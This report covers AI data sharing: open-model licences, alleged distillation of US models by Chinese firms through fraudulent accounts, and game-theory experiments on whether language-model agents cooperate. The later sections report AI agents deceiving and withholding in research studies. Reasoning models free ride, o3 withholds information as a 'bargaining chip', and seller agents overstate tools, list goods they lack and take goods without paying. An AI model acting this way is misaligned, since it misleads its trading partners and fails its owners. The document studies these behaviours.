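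In return, the same licence requires those who distribute a product based on Llama to display the words "Built with Llama". A new model trained with Llama's help must have a name that begins with "Llama". Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, requires products that use its Kimi K2 model to display that name if they have over 100 million monthly users or earn over $20 million a month. These terms give the developers publicity, but no data, improved weights or anything else that would help them train their next models.

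The GNU General Public License, which covers the core of the Linux operating system, requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the software to provide its source code on the same terms. A developer could likewise require companies that distribute an improved version of its model to release the new weights. The licence would also have to cover companies that keep the improved model on their own servers and sell only its answers, because they do not distribute the model. To enforce the licence, the original developer would have to discover that a rival's closed model was based on its own.

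### Learning from a rival's answers

Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer might send the teacher a hundred thousand programming problems, record the solutions and train the student to produce similar ones. The teacher's answers replace examples that people would otherwise have to write.

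Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum calls this authorised distillation, a term it also uses when an open model's licence permits distillation. A developer distilling its own model can use the larger model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Outsiders see only the answers. Companies hide the reasoning partly because a smaller model learns more from it than from the answers alone.

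The Forum describes several ways around this. An outsider can ask the teacher to explain its reasoning, to criticise and improve someone else's, or to grade the student's answers and explain the grades. Many honest customers make similar requests, so the developer has to look for patterns across many accounts.

Copying a model this way is cheap. If an exchange yields 2,000 tokens and the developer charges $15 per million tokens, the exchange costs 3 cents, and 16 million exchanges would cost about $500,000. The fee a distiller pays reflects the cost of serving an ordinary customer, not the cost of building the model.

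### Accusations and replies

US complaints about distillation go back at least to January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 attracted worldwide attention. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that White House AI adviser David Sacks raised the matter that month. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

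The most detailed public account came the same month, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

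Later figures were larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including these four, of industrial-scale distillation and described it as the core of the companies' development strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of that month.

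China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' claims as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as calling distillation a common and neutral technique that US companies use too, and accusing Washington of a double standard. The reply is correct about the technique, which Anthropic itself calls legitimate, but it does not address the allegation that the companies used false accounts and broke the terms of their access.

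When US officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model, several experts pointed to a lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used his company's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

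### How strong the evidence is

Large-scale distillation probably took place. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders cannot check these records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But its account also has support from a person familiar with Moonshot, who told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work and that it had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

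It is much less clear how far distillation explains the quality of the Chinese models. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, since millions of low-quality ones might not matter. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, according to its report on R1, so even 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could matter at that stage of training. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), which summarises a Reuters review, also describes the prevalence and effect of the practice as uncertain.

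The security agencies' advisory contains errors that weaken its account of DeepSeek. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025. The advisory may refer to later versions of V3 and R1, but it does not specify them. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model whose licence allows people to train on its outputs, so distilling it would be authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

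The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained by distillation. Including the fees for that data would hardly change the figure, since the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported would have cost $4,500 at 3 cents each. The objection makes more sense if it refers to what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data itself.

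Recent delays provide some indirect evidence of how much distillation helps. Constantin reports that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and that one of Reuters' sources partly blamed tougher safeguards. But new US rules on renting computing power abroad took effect the same month and could delay the model further, so the two causes will be hard to separate.

### Why cheap copying discourages trade

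Suppose one developer's coding skills are worth $50 million to a rival, and the developer would lose customers worth $20 million if the rival had them. A sale at any price between these amounts would benefit both, and together they would gain $30 million.

Now suppose the rival can get 80% of the benefit through distillation for $1 million. The developer then loses $16 million in customers and receives almost nothing. The rival would still pay for the full package, but only up to $11 million, which is the $10 million of benefit it can't get through distillation plus the $1 million it saves by not distilling. Selling would cost the developer another $4 million in customers. The two would therefore gain at most $7 million from trading, and legal fees or mistrust could easily use that up. The same reasoning applies if the rival would have paid in data instead of money.

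Safeguards can restore the reason to trade. If they limit distillation to 20% of the benefit and raise its cost to $5 million, the rival would pay up to $45 million for the full package. The developer would lose an additional $16 million, so there would again be a joint gain of $29 million. However, no such sale can take place between Anthropic and Chinese developers while Anthropic refuses to do business in China. In that case, better safeguards only protect Anthropic's lead.

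Safeguards can also harm honest users. The security agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Some data-sharing mechanisms similarly add noise to the data received by parties whose own data looks suspicious, but the rules are public and the parties know they will receive noisy data. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without being told.

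A developer that protects only its own models from distillation may drive distillers to its competitors' models. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers rushed to distil Google's Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI made their own models harder to copy. The distillers will compete with all three companies whichever model they copy. This gives US developers a reason to exchange information about suspicious accounts, although they share little else. Anthropic says it passes such information to other developers, and that those developers' observations helped it identify some of the distillers.

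### Agreements between competitors

Competition law limits what developers can agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar rule. Rivals may do research together if it benefits customers enough, so the law does not rule out a joint dataset or model. An exchange that revealed planned prices or release dates would be much riskier, as would a group formed to shut out other developers.

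Developers cannot always tell in advance which forms of collaboration competition law allows. In December 2024, the US competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Developers can probably warn each other about fraudulent accounts safely if each then decides for itself whom to block, but a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like a boycott. An agreement to delay or abandon a dangerous model might be the hardest to defend, because customers would lose a product, even if the public were safer.

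### Discoveries in return for restraint

Governments are not bound by competition law as companies are. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a theoretical model of a bargain between two states racing to develop a powerful technology, such as a transformative form of AI. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous line of research. Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get help with civilian nuclear power in return for not seeking nuclear weapons.

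Whether such a bargain works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are more valuable and the prize for winning is large, the leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it. In some cases, the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

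Paying the laggard to hold back would not work as well as sharing discoveries with it. Once the leader was too far ahead to catch, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal. If the laggard received all the money at the start, it could take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so both sides have a continuing reason to keep the agreement. Stafford and Trager find that such an agreement can hold even when neither side can perfectly observe the other's actions.

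Their model does not include distillation, in which a laggard learns from the outputs of the leader's public models. A laggard that can do this already obtains some of the leader's discoveries without giving up any research. To persuade the laggard to show restraint, the leader would have to offer knowledge that a model's answers do not reveal, such as its training methods or the results of failed experiments.

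## Language-model agents deciding whether to contribute

In the cases so far, people decide what to share. But AI agents, programs that use language models to act on a user's behalf, are starting to trade with each other. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes marketplaces, new in 2026, where users adopt each other's skills (reusable instructions for agents). *Memory as Asset* (2026) proposes a network in which agents would license or trade memories. An agent that can trade memories could also decide whether to add its owner's data to a pool.

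### The public goods game

Researchers often study such decisions with the public goods game. Suppose four players each hold 10 units and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. A unit in the pot is then worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so the giver loses 0.6 whatever the others do. If all four give everything, each ends up with 16. If one keeps its 10 units while the others give theirs, it ends up with 22 and the others with 12 each. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

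A unit can represent money a developer spends collecting data. Free riding is worse in this game than in simple pooling, where the lowest-cost developer still collects as much as it would alone. People do not usually play the equilibrium. According to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), they contribute 40% to 60% of their units in early rounds and less later.

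### Do reasoning models free ride more?

Two studies from 2025 found that some models designed to reason at length before answering contribute less than ordinary ones. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a single round with four players, who could give everything or nothing, and doubled the pot. They ran 100 trials with each model:

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
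|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so a comparison within one model is a better test. GPT-4o's contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% when the researchers made it work through the decision in 15 steps.

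Groups of GPT-4o and o1 also played ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding. But groups of four o1 players earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o players.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. The four ordinary models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never gave five or fewer. o1-mini gave five or fewer 69% of the time, and o1-preview 51%. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, but its rate of free riding also rose, from 7% to 30%.

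### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested newer models and compared several ways of getting them to cooperate. The models played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense.
- In the trust game, one player chooses how much to invest with another, who chooses whether to share the returns.
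- The public goods game had three players and a multiplier of 1.5.

The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and matched the models in every possible combination.

When playing a single round, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always made the selfish choice. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but in the public goods game it free rode in about 80% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated no more often when it answered without reasoning, so reasoning at the moment of decision cannot fully explain the selfish choices. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even ordinary models on written-out reasoning.

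GPT-4o's behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. It contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game but only about 20% of the time in CoopEval, although a contributed unit returned half a unit to the giver in both. CoopEval told the model to maximise its own points and to reason step by step, which may account for much of the difference.

### Four ways to support cooperation

CoopEval tested four mechanisms. Under **repetition**, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. Under **reputation**, players get new partners each round and see those partners' records. One version also shows the records of the partners' earlier partners.

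Under **mediation**, players can let a mediator choose for them. In the four-player game above, the mediator could contribute everything if all four delegate and nothing otherwise. If the other three delegate, a player gets 16 by delegating too and at most 10 by staying out.

**Contracts** are agreed payments that depend on what each player does. For example, a player could collect 0.25 from each of the other three for every unit it contributes. It would then get back 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 per unit, so it would gain by contributing, whatever the others did. If everyone contributes equally, the payments cancel out. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

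In the following results, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods game | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | 0.17 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | 0.10 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
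| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The last column simulates users switching to whichever models earn the most. Without a mechanism, users abandon GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperates. With repetition, mediation or contracts, they abandon models that defect or fail to use the mechanism well.

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, but universal defection is still an equilibrium under each. The differences between them therefore depend on how well the models use each mechanism. Contracts may have worked best in the public goods game because about 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping, whatever the others did. Tewolde cautions that the experiment compares particular versions of these mechanisms, and that reputation might work better if agents could agree on how to judge a record.

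Showing agents more past rounds can also reduce cooperation. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time in both cases.

### Newer tests that point the other way

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which players risk losing what they kept if their combined contributions miss a target. Most models contributed roughly their fair share even when there was no risk. None stopped contributing when paired with scripted partners who made every contribution a loss.

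In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), however, the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time on average with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. GPT-5.2 had nearly always defected in CoopEval's single rounds, so defecting there does not mean a model will free ride in every setting.

### Sharing that costs the sender nothing

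*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an exchange of replicable resources. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required pieces held by others. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers told the agents to maximise the group's total revenue, which was not the case in CoopEval. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks.

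Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as this program, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%. GPT-5-mini answered 45% of requests truthfully and o3 60%. In the notes it wrote before acting, o3 often planned to withhold information and once called a piece of it "a great bargaining chip", although the rules did not reward bargaining.

Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to test whether the agents were unwilling to share or just bad at it. When the system answered all requests automatically, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini reached 92% to 95% of the program's total. When it sent all requests automatically and left the answers to the agents, they reached only 15% to 19%. The researchers conclude that these models withheld information. This is less convincing for o3-mini, which had answered 95% of requests in the normal version. The automatic requests may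 have overwhelmed it.

When senders received a small bonus for each piece they shared ($1,000, or a tenth of the value of a task), o3 completed almost three times as many tasks. Telling agents exactly what to do (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) doubled GPT-5-mini's total. These agents did not compete for customers, so a developer might have to pay much more to get a rival's agent to share.

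### Agents that overstate what they sell

Agents may also misdescribe what they offer. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two markets from real tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram. Seller agents wrote the tools' descriptions, and their only instruction was to get their tool chosen more often. Buyer agents chose a tool for each question from the descriptions alone. The researchers had run every tool beforehand, so they knew which ones could answer.

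With all five tested models, sellers came to advertise types of data that their tools mostly failed to return. Buyers still found suitable tools with four of the models, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash the sellers' descriptions became so similar that buyers often picked a tool by its place in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon questions, where choosing at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram questions. The buyers could not test a tool or remember which ones had failed, so a data exchange that allows tests before purchase should suffer less.

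*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) simulated a market for second-hand goods in which sellers could list items they did not have or exaggerate their condition. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals the tested sellers agreed to went through despite one of these faults. When the researchers told agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Some agents also promised one item to several buyers, which would be harmless with a dataset that the seller can copy. Selling items that do not exist is closer to submitting fabricated data.

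Agents may also be quicker than people to exploit a badly designed rule. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines rules that assign participants to places according to their stated preferences. When a rule was not strategyproof, the agents misreported their preferences thoroughly if it benefited them. Under accuracy shaping, a developer can gain a lot by overstating its costs. A manager might not notice this or might hesitate to lie, but an agent told to maximise profit may well overstate them.

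### Agents that take without delivering

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) let 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents barter goods for 200 rounds. An agent that received an offer could take the goods and send nothing back. The researchers gradually added 16 programs that always cheated this way.

Mediation worked best, giving honest agents a total benefit of 1,556, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to each other and 1,130 with contracts. If both parties delegated a trade, the mediator carried out both halves, much as a trustee does when two developers swap files. Contracts did worse than no mechanism, unlike in CoopEval. Agents had to negotiate a new contract for each trade, and often rejected the proposals or let them expire. The number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Of the 3,330 contracts that came due, parties broke 21%,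 despite a penalty.

The researchers ran each condition only once, with one model, so the exact ranking may not hold. But a company that wants its agents to trade data should probably not rely on contracts that the agents write from scratch each time.

### From games to real datasets

No agent in these experiments had to decide whether to give a valuable dataset to its owner's competitor. A player in the public goods game gives up the units it contributes, whereas a developer that shares data still has it but risks losing customers. Yadav and colleagues' agents could copy information, but had no customers to lose. A company's agent would also have instructions about confidentiality and the law, and GPT-4o's results suggest that such instructions could greatly change the agent's behaviour. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which studies how much information agents should disclose in a market,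 calls for tests with real data and deployed agents.

Results can also become outdated quickly. In Toolflation, the number of claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence differed tenfold between models with identical instructions. A company that replaces its agent's model may therefore unintentionally change how honestly it trades, which makes its past record a less reliable guide for partners. Tang and colleagues recommend testing models as sellers before deploying them.

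Finally, an agent may not serve its owner well. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied widely across repetitions, but some of its contracts evidently transferred far too much to others.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* had Claude agents trade real goods for people. In two of its four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Opus 4.5. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* reports that Opus sold the same items for $3.64 more on average than Haiku and paid $2.45 less for equivalent ones. A small developer with a cheaper agent could similarly give away more data than it needed to.

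An owner may also profit from an agent's dishonesty. In BazaarBench, agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 when told to exploit others, mostly by selling items they never had. A data exchange therefore cannot rely on owners to keep their agents honest, and needs to hold owners responsible for what their agents submit.
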